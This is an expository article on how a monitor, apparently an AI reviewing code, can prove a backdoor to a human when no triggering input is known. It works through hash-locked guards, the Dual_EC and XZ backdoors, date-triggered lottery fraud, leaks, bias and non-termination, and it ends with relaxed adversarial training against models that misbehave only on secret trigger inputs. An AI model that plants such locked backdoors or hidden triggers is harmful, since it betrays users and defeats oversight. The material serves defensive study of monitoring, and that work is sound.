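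The generator uses two constants, both points on an elliptic curve. Multiplying such a point by a whole number is easy, but recovering the number from the result is very hard. In 2007, Shumow and Ferguson pointed out in *On the Possibility of a Back Door* that the standard didn't explain where one of the two points came from. They also showed that one point must equal the other multiplied by a secret number, and that anyone who knew this number could predict the generator's output.

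A toy version uses ordinary powers and replaces every result with its remainder after division by 23. The two constants are 8 and 5, and the generator's internal state, which should stay secret, starts at 7.

1. The generator raises 5 to the power 7 and outputs the result, 17.
2. It raises 8 to the power 7 to get its new state, 12.
3. It raises 5 to the power 12 and outputs the result, 18.

The secret number is 6, because 5^6 leaves the remainder 8. Someone who knows this and sees the first output can raise 17 to the power 6. The result is 12, the new state, and from there the second output is easy to predict. The trick works because the order of the powers doesn't matter:

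> (5^7)^6 = (5^6)^7, which has the same remainder as 8^7.

The secret number is called a discrete logarithm. Finding the 6 in the toy version takes at most 22 tries, but with 256-bit curves the number of possibilities has 78 digits. Finney (2007), in *Possible backdoor in FIPS SP 800-90 PRNG*, noted that whoever knows the discrete logarithm can reconstruct the generator's internal state from its outputs alone. The attack that Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG* describes needs only 32 bytes of output, and programs often reveal that many random bytes when setting up a connection.

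Any two constants of this kind have a number that links them, so its existence isn't suspicious. People disputed whether anyone knew the number. Shumow and Ferguson didn't know it, so they couldn't have used the backdoor themselves. In *Is there a backdoor in NIST’s SP800-90 Dual Ec pseudorandom number generator?* (2007), an online exchange from a few months after their presentation, one writer called the news appalling, and another replied that a backdoor was unlikely.

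By 2015, suspicion had grown, mainly because of documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 about the US National Security Agency (NSA). *Dual EC* (2015) treats the backdoor as real, traces it through the NSA's influence over the standards bodies, and describes how the generator avoided changes that would have destroyed the backdoor. The mathematics left open whether the NSA knew the number. This evidence answers that question, though it is not a mathematical proof.

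Dual_EC also differs from the other examples because no input makes the generator return a wrong answer, and the numbers it produces look the same whether or not someone can predict them. The witness would be the secret number itself rather than an input. This number is short, and anyone could check it by multiplying one of the two points by it and comparing the result with the other.

An honest designer could have prevented the suspicion by, for example, hashing a published sentence and using a fixed rule to turn the hash into the constant, a point on the curve. Anyone could then repeat the steps, and the designer would have no practical way to learn the number that links this point to the other one. It is therefore reasonable to ask where an unexplained constant came from, although the explanation may be missing only because nobody wrote it down.

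Researchers have demonstrated the attack by choosing a secret number and computing one of the generator's constants from it. When they replaced the standard constants with their own, they could predict the generator's output.

### Changing the lock

In both the XZ and Dual_EC demonstrations, the researchers got around the missing secret by changing a constant in the program so that they held the secret themselves. They then ran the program without changing anything else.

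| Program | What only the author may know | What the demonstration changes | What the changed program does |
|---|---|---|---|
| `is_odd_locked` | an even number whose hash is `Y` | `Y` | calls an even number odd |
| XZ Utils | a private key | the public key | runs commands without a login |
| Dual_EC_DRBG | the number that links the constants | one of the constants | produces output that the researchers can predict |

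In `is_odd_locked`, the monitor can replace `Y` with the hash of 1,000. The changed function then returns True for 1,000, which the human can check as quickly as any other exploit input.

For the accusation to hold, the payload must do harm if the guard opens, and someone must be able to open the original guard. Running the changed program gives good evidence of the first but none of the second, because the monitor only opened a guard that it had installed itself. An exploit input for the original program would have proved both.

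Running the code may also not be enough to establish the first premise. The payload of `is_odd_locked` always returns True, which is wrong for 1,000 but right for 1,001. If the author's secret number is odd, the locked branch gives the right answer for it, and the human would have to read the payload to notice that it always returns True. XZ Utils doesn't have this problem, because its payload runs whatever command the attacker sends.

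Changing a constant can even make code without a backdoor appear to have one. A login program normally stores a hash of the administrator's password, so that anyone who steals the file doesn't learn the password. A monitor could replace that hash with the hash of a password it chose and then log in as the administrator. The demonstration would look a lot like the one for XZ Utils, but it would only show that a login program admits people who know the password. To tell the two apart, the human needs to check in the specification whether the program is supposed to grant access to someone with a password or key at that point.

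Deleting the guard so that the payload always runs would be simpler but would prove less. Suppose a banking program has a branch for negative balances, but earlier checks make negative balances impossible. Forcing that branch to run could produce an absurd result that no customer could cause. Changing only the constant leaves the guard's logic in place, so a successful run also shows that an outside input can pass the guard and reach the payload. The human should use a standard tool to confirm that the two versions differ only in the constant.

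Cryptographers also use weakened versions as evidence. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that the attack is very easy to verify because it runs in a few hours on a weaker version of the scheme. Anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys and signs messages of their choice. This doesn't show how much longer the attack would take on the full version, but researchers can estimate that by analysing the method. Running a program with a changed lock gives no similar basis for estimating whether somebody holds the original key.

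Evidence for the second premise has to come from elsewhere, sometimes from the history of the constant. In December 2015, the network equipment maker Juniper disclosed unauthorised code in its firewalls, and researchers found that somebody had replaced the firewalls' Dual_EC constant. The new constant doesn't reveal the secret number behind it, but an intruder who didn't know that number would have had little reason to make the change.

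A function's purpose can also be evidence of a backdoor. Checking whether a number is odd requires no secrets, so a hash comparison in `is_odd` is hard to explain innocently. It could be left over from an experiment, with a constant that nobody can match, but then the author could delete it without losing anything.

All of this assumes that the monitor can find the constant. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* describes theoretical work on classifiers, machine-learning models that sort inputs into categories, such as loan applications to approve or deny. Whoever trains a classifier could build in a backdoor that works only for someone who knows a secret way to adjust the input. A trained model consists of a huge number of learned values and has no readable `if` statement, so the monitor may be unable to find a lock, let alone change it.

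### The end of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption from 1999 that theorists had often used to argue that searches of this kind must be slow. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of true-or-false variables makes a formula true. The formula consists of conditions joined by "and", and each condition consists of three variables (or their opposites) joined by "or". Under the hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT would need at least 2^(*cn*) steps on the hardest formulas with *n* variables, for some fixed *c* greater than zero.

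Triggering a payload can require solving such a formula, so if the hypothesis had been true, any method that finds exploit inputs for all programs of limited size would sometimes have needed exponential time.

The hypothesis is false. OpenAI's algorithm solves 3-SAT, and even counts the solutions, in a time that Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives, apart from a smaller factor, as

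> 2^*O*(*n* log log *n* / √(log *n*)).

The *O* hides a constant, but √(log *n*) grows faster than log log *n*, so the exponent eventually falls below *cn* for every fixed *c*. A Claude model found the core of a similar algorithm on October 16 with no human input, according to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

The equation sha256(*x*) = *Y* can also be written as a 3-SAT formula, so this could in principle help a monitor, but in practice it makes no difference to the lock. The formula needs tens of thousands of variables because it must represent every intermediate step of the hash as well as *x*. For a formula with 65,536 variables, with the hidden constant set to 1 and logarithms to base 2, log *n* is 16, and both its square root and log log *n* are 4. The fraction is therefore 1, and the bound is 2^65,536 steps, which is no better than trying every setting of every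 variable. Guessing a 256-bit *x* directly takes at most 2^256 tries.

The refutation also led to a faster general method for any search whose answers take *T* steps to check. The method's exponent depends on *T*, not on the length of the secret, and checking a hash takes thousands of steps, so guessing the secret is still faster.

The hypothesis was about the hardest formulas of each size, but a lock has to resist attack for a secret that the author chose at random, so the hypothesis never guaranteed that hashes are hard to reverse. Its refutation removes an argument that finding exploit inputs must be slow in the worst case, but barely changes the reasons for trusting SHA-256.

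Future versions of the algorithm might be faster. Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) predicts that none will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, the technique behind existing solvers. Those solvers handle many practical puzzles well, but they can't reverse full SHA-256.

Resolving P versus NP would matter more. If P equalled NP, a polynomial-time method could reverse any function that is easy to compute, so one-way functions would not exist, although the method might be too slow to use. The problem was still open on December 3, 2026, when Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* advised readers not to expect AI to settle it soon. If P and NP differ, 3-SAT has no polynomial-time algorithm, but it could still have one that runs much faster than exponential time.

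### Which locks the December 2026 discoveries affect

A weakness in the cryptography itself would threaten locked guards more directly. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies didn't name the algorithms, so outsiders can't be sure whether hash functions are among them.

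There is a good indirect reason to think they aren't. The two companies also state that the findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand future quantum computers. One of these standards, the signature scheme SLH-DSA, is built from hash functions, and some versions use SHA-256. A practical way to find preimages for SHA-256 would break those versions. If the companies' statement is accurate, a SHA-256 guard should be as hard to open as before.

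NIST (2026) also expressed confidence in its post-quantum standards, but Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the agency's assessment appears to concern research Anthropic had already published, not the undisclosed weaknesses.

The available clues point to elliptic curves. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Valsorda, who inferred from the government's guidance that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts believed. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing and advised people to assume that the problem affects elliptic curves and RSA, another widely used system. Soghoian also reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a reliable source that one curve, P-256, was broken. Cryptographers may use "broken" to mean only that an attack is faster than it should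 be.

The attacks Anthropic published in July don't involve hash functions either. They target HAWK and a reduced version of AES, a standard method of encrypting data.

If Valsorda is right, people other than the author may now be able to trigger a backdoor that checks for a signature on a 256-bit curve. The XZ backdoor used a larger, 448-bit curve, so his inference doesn't directly apply to it.

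One version of Dual_EC uses the curve P-256, and the secret that links its two constants is a discrete logarithm on that curve. If an attack on P-256 became practical, someone could compute this secret, which Shumow and Ferguson couldn't provide in 2007, and anyone could check it. That would prove that the standard's own constants are exploitable now. It wouldn't prove that the designers knew the secret, because a value computed in 2026 would be identical to one kept since before the standard appeared.

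## Harms that no single short input shows

Dual_EC_DRBG is harmful even though it has no exploit input. Code can also do harm without one in simpler ways. It may leak private data through correct answers, slightly favour one outcome, misbehave only on certain dates, fail only when combined with another component, or never return an answer. Checkable proof often still exists, but it is larger than a single input or of a different kind.

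### Two runs that differ only in the secret

Suppose a shop needs a number for each receipt, and any number will do as long as no two receipts share it. An AI writes this function:

```python
def receipt(n, pin):          # n counts the receipts, pin is secret
    return 2 * n + pin % 2
```

For receipt 500, the function returns 1000 if the customer's PIN is even and 1001 if it is odd. Both numbers are valid, because no other receipt can have either of them. But anyone who sees the number learns whether the PIN is even or odd, which halves the number of PINs a thief has to try. A differential check against a reference solution doesn't help, because the reference may return a different valid number.

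The human exposes the leak by running the function twice and changing only the secret PIN. `receipt(500, 1234)` returns 1000 and `receipt(500, 1235)` returns 1001, so the PIN must have caused the difference. The witness is one public input and two secrets.

Neither run is evidence by itself. A harmless function that always returns 2*n* would also give 1000 in the first run, and one that always returns 2*n* + 1 would give 1001 in the second. A rule that checks runs one at a time must allow both runs, or it would flag a harmless function, so it must also allow `receipt`.

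*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) develops a general theory of such rules. It models a run as a trace, the sequence of states a system passes through. A trace property is a set of permitted traces, and a system satisfies it if all of the system's traces are in the set. A hyperproperty is a set of permitted *sets* of traces, so whether a system satisfies it depends on all of the system's possible runs together. "The program never writes to the network after reading a file" is a trace property, because a single run can violate it. "The receipt number does not depend on the PIN" is a hyperproperty that no trace property can express.

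Some rules take more than two runs to break. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that splits a secret into *k* shares, which together are enough to reconstruct it. If the system may output any of the shares but never all of them, the evidence may have to include *k* runs, each harmless on its own. They call a rule *k*-safety if *k* finite traces are always enough to show a violation, and prove that checking it is equivalent to checking an ordinary trace property of *k* copies of the system running side by side. For `receipt`, two copies are enough:

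```python
def leaks(n, pin1, pin2):
    return receipt(n, pin1) != receipt(n, pin2)
```

`leaks` should always return False, but `leaks(500, 1234, 1235)` returns True. These three numbers are an ordinary exploit input for the combined program, and a monitor can search for them with a fuzzer or a constraint solver.

The human still needs a policy on what the program may reveal. A login program must respond differently when the stored password changes, so a difference between two runs does not prove that the program leaks more than it should. The comparison must also include everything an outsider can observe, such as how long the program takes.

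Randomness makes leaks harder to demonstrate, because two runs can differ by chance. Fixing the random seed doesn't solve this, because an encryption program run with a fixed seed gives different outputs for different messages even when it hides them perfectly from anyone who doesn't know the seed.

Some policies for such programs require only that every output an outsider sees could also have occurred with a different secret. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (2025) points out that someone who only watches runs can never declare such a policy broken, because a run with the same output and a different secret may still appear. Analysing the code can reveal violations, and *Finding ∀∃ Hyperbugs using Symbolic Execution* (Correnson, Nießen and colleagues, 2025) presents an automatic search that can produce concrete counterexamples.

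These policies can also be too weak. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit. Both outputs are possible whatever the secret is, so the system satisfies the policy. But if it chooses among the three options with equal probability, it still leaks information about the secret, though only through how often each output occurs. It outputs 1 two-thirds of the time when the secret is 1 and one-third of the time when the secret is 0.

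### 6.25 million coin flips

A generator that should return 1 with probability 0.5 might instead return it with probability 0.501. No output or sequence of outputs is wrong, because a fair generator could produce it too. Evidence of the bias has to come from counting the 1s across many outputs.

In *n* flips of a fair coin, the share of ones is 0.5 on average. Its standard error, the typical distance from that average, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / *n*), or 0.5 / √*n*. For the bias of 0.001 to equal five standard errors,

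> 0.001 = 5 × 0.5 / √*n*, so √*n* = 2,500 and *n* = 6,250,000.

In 6.25 million flips, the biased generator returns 3,131,250 ones on average, which is 6,250 more than half. For a fair generator, that excess is five standard errors of 1,250 each, and one at least that large occurs only about once in 3.5 million experiments.

The biased generator's count also varies, so it has only an even chance of reaching five standard errors with 6.25 million flips, and about a 98% chance with 12.25 million.

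For a bias of ε, the formula becomes *n* = 25 / (4ε²), so a bias ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many flips to detect. At a hundred million flips a second, detecting a bias of one in a billion would take about 2,000 years. Large differences need far less data. In Clarkson and Schneider's example, about 100 runs with each value of the secret bit are enough to expose the leak, if the system chooses among its options with equal probability.

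How the monitor found 354 made no difference for `is_odd`, but how the sample was chosen matters a great deal when showing that a generator is biased. A monitor that tries millions of seeds on a fair generator will probably find one that gives an excess of five standard errors. The human should therefore decide on the number of flips in advance and choose the seed without the monitor's help.

The code may allow a shorter proof. Suppose the generator works like this:

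```python
def coin(r):                  # r is a random whole number from 0 to 999
    return 1 if r < 501 else 0
```

The human can run `coin` on all 1,000 values of `r` and count 501 ones. If every value of `r` is equally likely, this count proves the exact bias without statistics. None of the 1,000 values is an exploit input, because a fair coin could return either result for any one of them, as long as it returns each result for 500 values.

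Bäumer (2024), in *CVE-2024-31497*, reported a harmful bias of this kind in PuTTY, a program for logging in to remote computers. To sign a message with one type of key, PuTTY generates a nonce, a secret random number meant for a single signature. The first nine bits of each nonce were always zero. A fair generator would produce nine leading zeros once in 512 tries, and three such nonces in a row only once in 134 million, so anyone who can inspect the nonces needs only three signatures to see the problem.

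An outsider can't see the nonces but can calculate the private key from about 60 signatures. For a convincing demonstration, the human creates a new key, gives the monitor 60 signatures made with it, and checks whether the monitor can return the private key.

Averages over all runs raise a similar problem. Clarkson and Schneider discuss a requirement that a service's mean response time, over all its runs, be at most one second. No finite number of slow responses strictly proves a violation, because enough fast ones could still bring the mean down. A sample of runs is good evidence only if those runs are typical.

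### The lottery draw of December 29

A guard can also depend on something outside the program's declared input, such as the date, the machine or earlier requests. The same *x* can then give different outputs, so the witness has to also specify those conditions.

The Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2016) describes a lottery fraud of this kind. The state's Megabucks game used computers built by the Multi-State Lottery Association, and the association's security director, Eddie Tipton, had allegedly altered their software. The guard required three things:

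- it was the 147th, 327th or 363rd day of the year,
- it was a Wednesday or a Saturday, and
- it was after 8 p.m.

When all three were true, the machine calculated the winning numbers from facts Tipton could know in advance, such as the machine's name. In 2017, Tipton admitted in court that he had written code that let him predict winning numbers.

Any six different numbers from 1 to 49 are a valid result, so no draw had a wrong output. Only four of the more than 300 draws between December 29, 2007 and December 29, 2010 met the conditions, far too few to show up in statistics on the results. An examiner recreated the conditions of those four draws on the original machines and got the same winning numbers each time. This repeatability, which usually makes a run more convincing, was itself the defect, because a machine that draws at random would match a given result about once in 14 million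 tries.

The settings that trigger this guard fit on one line, but the evidence also includes the machine. Investigators had to rely on the lottery's assurance that the machines had been in locked storage since 2013 and that, as far as officials knew, nobody had touched them. Rebuilding a machine from the officially verified software would not have helped, because the verified version of the file didn't contain the altered code. A human who rebuilds an environment has to keep the suspect code unchanged.

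Sometimes the environment is easy to rebuild. The Justice Department's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced* describes code that a developer, Davis Lu, planted at his company to lock out every user if his account in the staff directory was disabled. The code took effect in September 2019, when the company put him on leave, and affected thousands of people. To test such code, a human can set up a small directory with a few invented accounts, disable the author's account and see whether the others can still log in. The human doesn't have to trust a recording, because they built the whole environment themselves.

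The payload may not trigger every time, even in the right environment. *9 Malicious NuGet Packages Deliver Time-Delayed Destructive Payloads* (Pandya, 2025) analyses a set of harmful software packages, most of which activate on dates in 2027 and 2028. From then on, each database query has about a 20% chance of crashing the application. A tester who sets the clock forward and runs one query will usually see no crash, but 21 queries give about a 99% chance of one. Another package, for controlling industrial machines, can crash the application as soon as it is installed. After 30 to 90 minutes, it also starts dropping most of the commands that write data to the machine, while reporting success. To notice this, a tester has to run the package for long enough and check the machine itself, not just the program's output.

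A guard can also count earlier requests:

```python
calls = 0
def is_odd_counting(x):
    global calls
    calls = calls + 1
    if calls == 1000000:      # guard
        return True           # payload
    return x % 2 == 1
```

If someone keeps calling this function with 354, it returns the right answer 999,999 times and then a wrong one. A short script can generate all million calls, but there may be no short script that generates a real history, such as several years of customer orders.

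The human could save time by setting `calls` to 999,999 and calling the function once. This shows what happens in that state but not that the program can reach it. A counter can obviously reach 999,999, but for a database with millions of records, the monitor may need to supply the requests that produce the state.

The monitor also has to identify which parts of the environment matter. In 2017, Xu and colleagues knew of no symbolic execution tool that could do this automatically. If the monitor can't reliably identify them, it can record everything, but this makes the witness larger and gives the human more to trust.

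### One cent too many

Two components can each meet their specification and still fail together. Suppose a payment system splits each payment between two sellers, and a separate component calculates each seller's share. Both specifications require half the payment in whole cents, with rounding allowed in either direction.

```python
def first_share(cents):
    return (cents + 1) // 2   # half, rounded up

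def second_share(cents):
    return (cents + 1) // 2   # half, rounded up
```

For a payment of 101 cents, each of the two functions returns 51, which is acceptable on its own. Together they pay out 102 cents, one more than the system received. The witness has to include both components, the input 101, and the requirement that the shares add up to the payment. Without that requirement, the human has no way to judge whether the combined result is correct.

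The usual test of removing the accused lines doesn't identify a culprit here. Changing either function alone to round down corrects the total, so each author can blame the other. Changing both loses a cent. Whoever failed to specify which function should round down may have made the real mistake.

The combination may be hard to find, even though the run is easy to check. A system with 200 components has 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million groups of three. A monitor that reviews each component separately could correctly approve both functions and still miss the fault. The human also has to confirm that the versions named in the accusation run together, since there is no fault if the company replaced one before installing the other.

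Components that run at the same time can also fail because of the order of their steps. Suppose two threads each add 1 to a counter that starts at 0. If both read 0 before either writes its result, both write 1 and the final value is 1 instead of 2. The witness must include the order of the reads and writes, and the human needs a tool that can replay them in that order.

### Programs that never answer

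A program that runs forever never produces a wrong output, so unless the specification sets a time limit, no run of any length can show that the program is faulty.

This version of the function works by subtracting 2 until it reaches 1 or 0:

```python
def is_odd_stuck(x):          # x is a whole number, 0 or more
    while x > 1:
        if x == 354:          # guard
            x = x + 2         # payload
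        else:
            x = x - 2
    return x == 1
```

If `x` is 354, the payload changes it to 356. The next pass through the loop changes it back to 354. Nothing else affects what the program does, so it must repeat these two steps forever. The human can verify this after watching two passes.

Some programs run forever without repeating a state. If the guard were `x >= 354 and x % 2 == 0`, an input of 354 would become 356, then 358, and keep growing. The witness for such a program is a set of states that it can't leave, in this case the even numbers from 354 up. The human has to check that the program enters the set, that every step from a state in the set stays in the set, and that the loop doesn't end anywhere in it. A repeating cycle is the special case in which the set is finite.

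Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, tested whether language models could prove that a program can run forever on some input. They used 2,328 C programs from a software verification competition, about a third of which can. When a model predicted that a program could run forever, it also had to supply a graph of program states and the steps between them, including a cycle. Standard tools can verify such a graph in under a second.

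GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised almost all the programs that could run forever, but only about 41% of their correct verdicts came with a valid graph. Most of the invalid graphs, including all of GPT-5's, were well formed but did not describe a real endless run. These are 2025 models, so newer ones may do better.

Sultan and colleagues also tried a simpler format, a condition that describes every input on which the program never ends. For `is_odd_stuck`, the condition would be "`x` is even and at least 354". On 40 short programs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the right condition in 87% of attempts and a valid graph in 80%. The small gap suggests that the length and complexity of the programs caused more of the failures in the main test than the graph format did.

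A condition is easier to read than a graph, but it is not a proof. The researchers could grade the answers because people had already worked out the correct conditions. Someone who receives "`x` is even and at least 354" from a monitor knows which inputs to try, but still needs a reason to believe the program will never finish on them.

No checker can accept a valid proof for every program that never halts and also reject every false proof. If one could, a computer could decide whether any program halts by running it while trying every possible proof that it never halts. Eventually either the program would halt or the checker would accept a proof, but Turing proved that no computer can decide this for every program. So a monitor may be right that a program never halts but have no proof that the checker would accept.

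A program can also leak a secret by finishing for one value of the secret and running forever for another. Clarkson and Schneider show that two finite observations can't prove this leak, because the unfinished run might still finish with the same result. The evidence must include one finished run and a proof that the other never finishes.

### How far a larger "input" goes

An input could include everything that determines a run, such as the clock, the random seed, earlier requests, the versions of all components and the order of their steps. Then failures that depend on the environment, history or interactions have ordinary exploit inputs. Leaks from programs without randomness do too, if the input includes two different secrets and the checker runs a copy of the program with each. But the human has more to check before accepting an input as valid, because the date, history or combination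 of components must be one that could occur in real use.

Allowing larger inputs doesn't make a bias show up as a single wrong output, because the harm lies in how often each result occurs. It also doesn't help with programs that never stop, unless there is a time limit.

| Harm | Shortest checkable evidence | Size | Who can check it | Is a larger input enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak without randomness | One public input and two secrets | Three numbers for `receipt` | Anyone who can run the program twice and knows what it may reveal | Yes |
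| Bias, or a leak through random outputs | A new sample and a statistical test | 6.25 million flips for a bias of 0.001 | Someone who can draw the sample independently and interpret the test | No, unless the checker can try every random value |
| Guard on the date, machine or other surroundings | The settings and an unaltered copy of the accused code | From one line of settings to an entire machine | Someone who can rebuild the environment or has reason to trust a recording | Yes |
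| Guard on earlier requests | The full history, or a script that generates it | From a few lines to years of records | Anyone who can replay the history | Yes |
| Interaction | Both components, an input and a requirement for the combined result | Two components and the number 101 for the payment system | Someone who can run them together and confirm that they are used together | Yes |
| Non-termination | An input and a repeating state, or a set of states that the program can't leave | Two states for `is_odd_stuck`, but some programs have no proof that a given checker accepts | A proof-checking tool, or someone who can follow the loop | Only if there is a time limit |

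## What a monitor can offer when it has no exploit input

A monitor can show that the payload gives wrong answers once the guard opens by changing the constant in `is_odd_locked`, but it can't show that anyone can open the original guard. Opening that guard requires an even number whose SHA-256 hash is `Y`. Other kinds of evidence and some precautions can help. They differ mainly in how much the human has to trust, from a small proof checker to somebody's judgement.

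### Witnesses in the software-verification competition

Researchers who build program verifiers have a similar problem. A verifier analyses a program and reports whether it can violate a given property, such as never dividing by zero. Verifiers also have bugs. In *Verification Witnesses, SV-COMP, and Test-Comp*, Strejček reports that only six of the 72 verifiers that entered the main category of the annual SV-COMP competition between 2018 and 2023 gave no wrong results.

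The organisers therefore ask for a witness with each result, and separate tools called validators check it. A result counts as correct only if at least one validator confirms its witness, according to a software security course that covers the competition (UNSW, 2026). In 2026, validators examined 229,118 witnesses from verifiers of C programs, as Beyer and Strejček (2026) report in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB*.

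A violation witness supports the claim that a program can go wrong. Strejček's example, translated here from C, adds up a list of bytes:

```python
def add_bytes(values):        # one or more numbers from 0 to 255
    s = 0
    for v in values:
        s = (s + v) % 256     # s is a single byte too
    if s < v:                 # v is now the last value
        error()
```

The values 224 and 63 add up to 287, which is too large for a byte and wraps around to 31. Since 31 is less than 63, the program reaches the error. A witness that gives both values is an ordinary exploit input. It describes a single run, and the validator only has to replay it.

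A witness may also give less detail. It could specify only that the list has two values and leave the validator to find them, which is easy because almost half of the 65,536 possible pairs cause the error. It could even specify only that the run goes through the loop and then reaches the error. Strejček calls such a witness valid but not very useful. A violation witness is valid if at least one of the runs it describes violates the property.

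The format allows these gaps because a complete record of a run can be huge. It may have to include the order in which threads ran, the addresses of memory blocks and the order in which C evaluated the parts of an expression. One of Strejček's examples takes no input, yet a variable in it can end up as 3, 4, 5 or 6 depending on the order of evaluation.

A monitor could write a violation witness for `is_odd_locked` by stating that `x` is even and the run enters the guarded branch. The witness is valid if a suitable number exists, but the validator would have to find that number and has no better way to do so than the monitor. *SV-LIB 1.0* (2025), which defines a newer witness format, describes validation as verification with the witness as an aid, but for a locked guard, the only useful aid would be the secret itself.

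Verifiers can also produce correctness witnesses, which support the claim that a program satisfies a property. These usually consist of invariants, conditions that hold every time the program reaches a certain point. Suppose `s` is a larger integer that doesn't wrap around at 256, and the list has at most 255 values. One loop invariant is that `s` is at most 255 × *i* after *i* values. The sum therefore never exceeds 65,025, so it can't wrap around and end up smaller than the last value. The validator confirms both the invariant and the property.

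Correctness witnesses are harder to rely on. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of one verifier's development, cautions that witness validation has known limits, particularly for correctness witnesses. In 2026, SV-COMP didn't support them for memory safety in C. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), the organisers of this sister competition for neural networks now require a witness for every counterexample. Requiring proofs that no counterexample exists, which is harder, is a longer-term goal.

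### Proving that a bad state is reachable

A monitor can also try to prove that a failing run is possible without replaying one. Peter O'Hearn's incorrectness logic, from 2020, is a set of rules for such proofs. Its statements have the form

> [*p*] *C* [*q*]

where *C* is a piece of code and *p* and *q* are sets of states. The statement means that *C* can reach every state in *q* from some state in *p*. The set *q* may leave out states that the program can reach, but it can't include any that the program can't reach. If *q* contains even one wrong answer, the defect is real. (The older Hoare logic, which suits proofs of correctness, works the other way round. Every run that starts in *p* and finishes must end in *q*, but *q* may include states that never occur.)

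For `is_odd_locked`, the monitor can prove this statement:

> [*x* is even and sha256(*x*) = *Y*] is_odd_locked(*x*) [*x* is even, sha256(*x*) = *Y* and the result is True]

The proof is short, and a machine can check it. But if no even number has the hash `Y`, the statement is still true because both sets are empty. The accusation therefore depends on whether a matching even number exists, and the human has to take that on trust.

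Even a proof that a bad input exists may not be worth much. This function tests whether two whole numbers are equal by comparing their hashes, as many storage systems do with files:

```python
def same(x, z):
    return sha256(x) == sha256(z)
```

There are infinitely many whole numbers and only 2^256 hashes, so some different numbers share a hash, and `same` wrongly treats them as equal. This proves that `same` contains a backdoor under the behavioural definition. But nobody, including the author, knows such a pair, and engineers use the method because they don't expect anyone to find one. With `is_odd_locked`, by contrast, the monitor may be unable to prove that a matching number exists, but the author may have one written down.

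### Making the author prove the code correct

The human can avoid the question by asking the author for a proof. George Necula worked out a version of this in the 1990s for people who want to run code from strangers. In his proof-carrying code,

1. the recipient publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may read only its own memory,
2. the recipient's software derives from the program a logical formula whose truth guarantees that the program obeys the policy,
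3. the author sends a proof of the formula along with the program, and
4. a small checker on the recipient's machine verifies every step of the proof before the program runs.

Finding the proof may take the author a long time, but checking it is mechanical. The recipient doesn't have to trust the author or the network that delivered the program. If someone alters the code in transit, either the proof no longer matches it, or the proof still guarantees that the altered program obeys the policy.

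For a suspected backdoor, the policy would be that the program matches its specification on every valid input. When the monitor flags a branch, the author has to prove that the program meets this policy with the branch in place. Otherwise, the branch is removed. The human doesn't have to trust the monitor, because it doesn't have to prove anything.

Whoever wrote `is_odd_locked` would have to prove that no even number has the hash `Y`. If they chose `Y` to match an even number, this is false and no proof exists. If `Y` is a made-up constant and `x` can have at most 128 bits, it is almost certainly true, but the only known way to prove it is to try every number, so an honest author would fail too. An honest author can delete the branch, though, and the proof is then trivial because the remaining code is identical to the reference solution.

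An author can't remove the hash comparison from a login program so easily. The specification has to require that anyone who supplies the right password gets access, and the author can then prove that nobody else does. The proof shows only that the code follows the specification.

Most of the work in this approach is therefore writing a correct specification. Even a simple one is easy to get wrong. A specification for a sorting function might require the output to be in ascending order. A function that always returns an empty list satisfies this, so the specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. For a payment system, the full list of requirements may be longer than the program. A proof that every output is right also doesn't rule out a leak like the one in `receipt`, where every output was acceptable.

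Writing the proofs used to take a comparable amount of work, but AI has reduced it. In a 2025 benchmark, Bursuc and colleagues gave language models formal specifications and asked for programs with machine-checkable proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44% in Verus, a verifier for Rust, and 27% in the proof language Lean. These figures probably understate what AI systems can do now, since they have since produced computer-checked proofs of much harder mathematics, including the algebraic analogue of P versus NP. However, the benchmark supplied the specifications, while someone reviewing a new program would have to write one or check one that an AI had written.

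### Describing an input that nobody can supply

If no proof is available, the monitor can describe the inputs that would make the program fail. This idea comes from research on adversarial training, a way to make AI models safer. A second AI, the adversary, searches for inputs that make the model misbehave, and the training process penalises the model for each one. The method fails if the adversary can recognise a bad input but can't construct it.

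Paul Christiano's standard example is a model that behaves well until its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a factoring contest. Even an adversary that understands the model perfectly can't construct that input without factoring the number. In 2019, Christiano proposed letting the adversary describe a class of inputs instead. Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* calls such a description a pseudo-input and quotes Christiano's two conditions. A model should be able to behave acceptably on every pseudo-input without too much difficulty, and the adversary should be able to easily produce one that exposes a bad model.

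The first condition limits what a description may contain. It allows "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" but excludes "an input that would make the model want to kill everyone", because that assumes the bad behaviour that the adversary is supposed to demonstrate. No model could pass a test that allowed descriptions like the second.

Hubinger replaced this restriction with probabilities. If α is a description, the chance that the model misbehaves in use is roughly

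> the largest value, over all α, of P(an input fits α) × P(the model misbehaves, given that the input fits α).

We no longer need to ban descriptions that assume the bad behaviour, because when such a description makes the second factor 1, the first factor becomes the probability that the adversary was trying to estimate.

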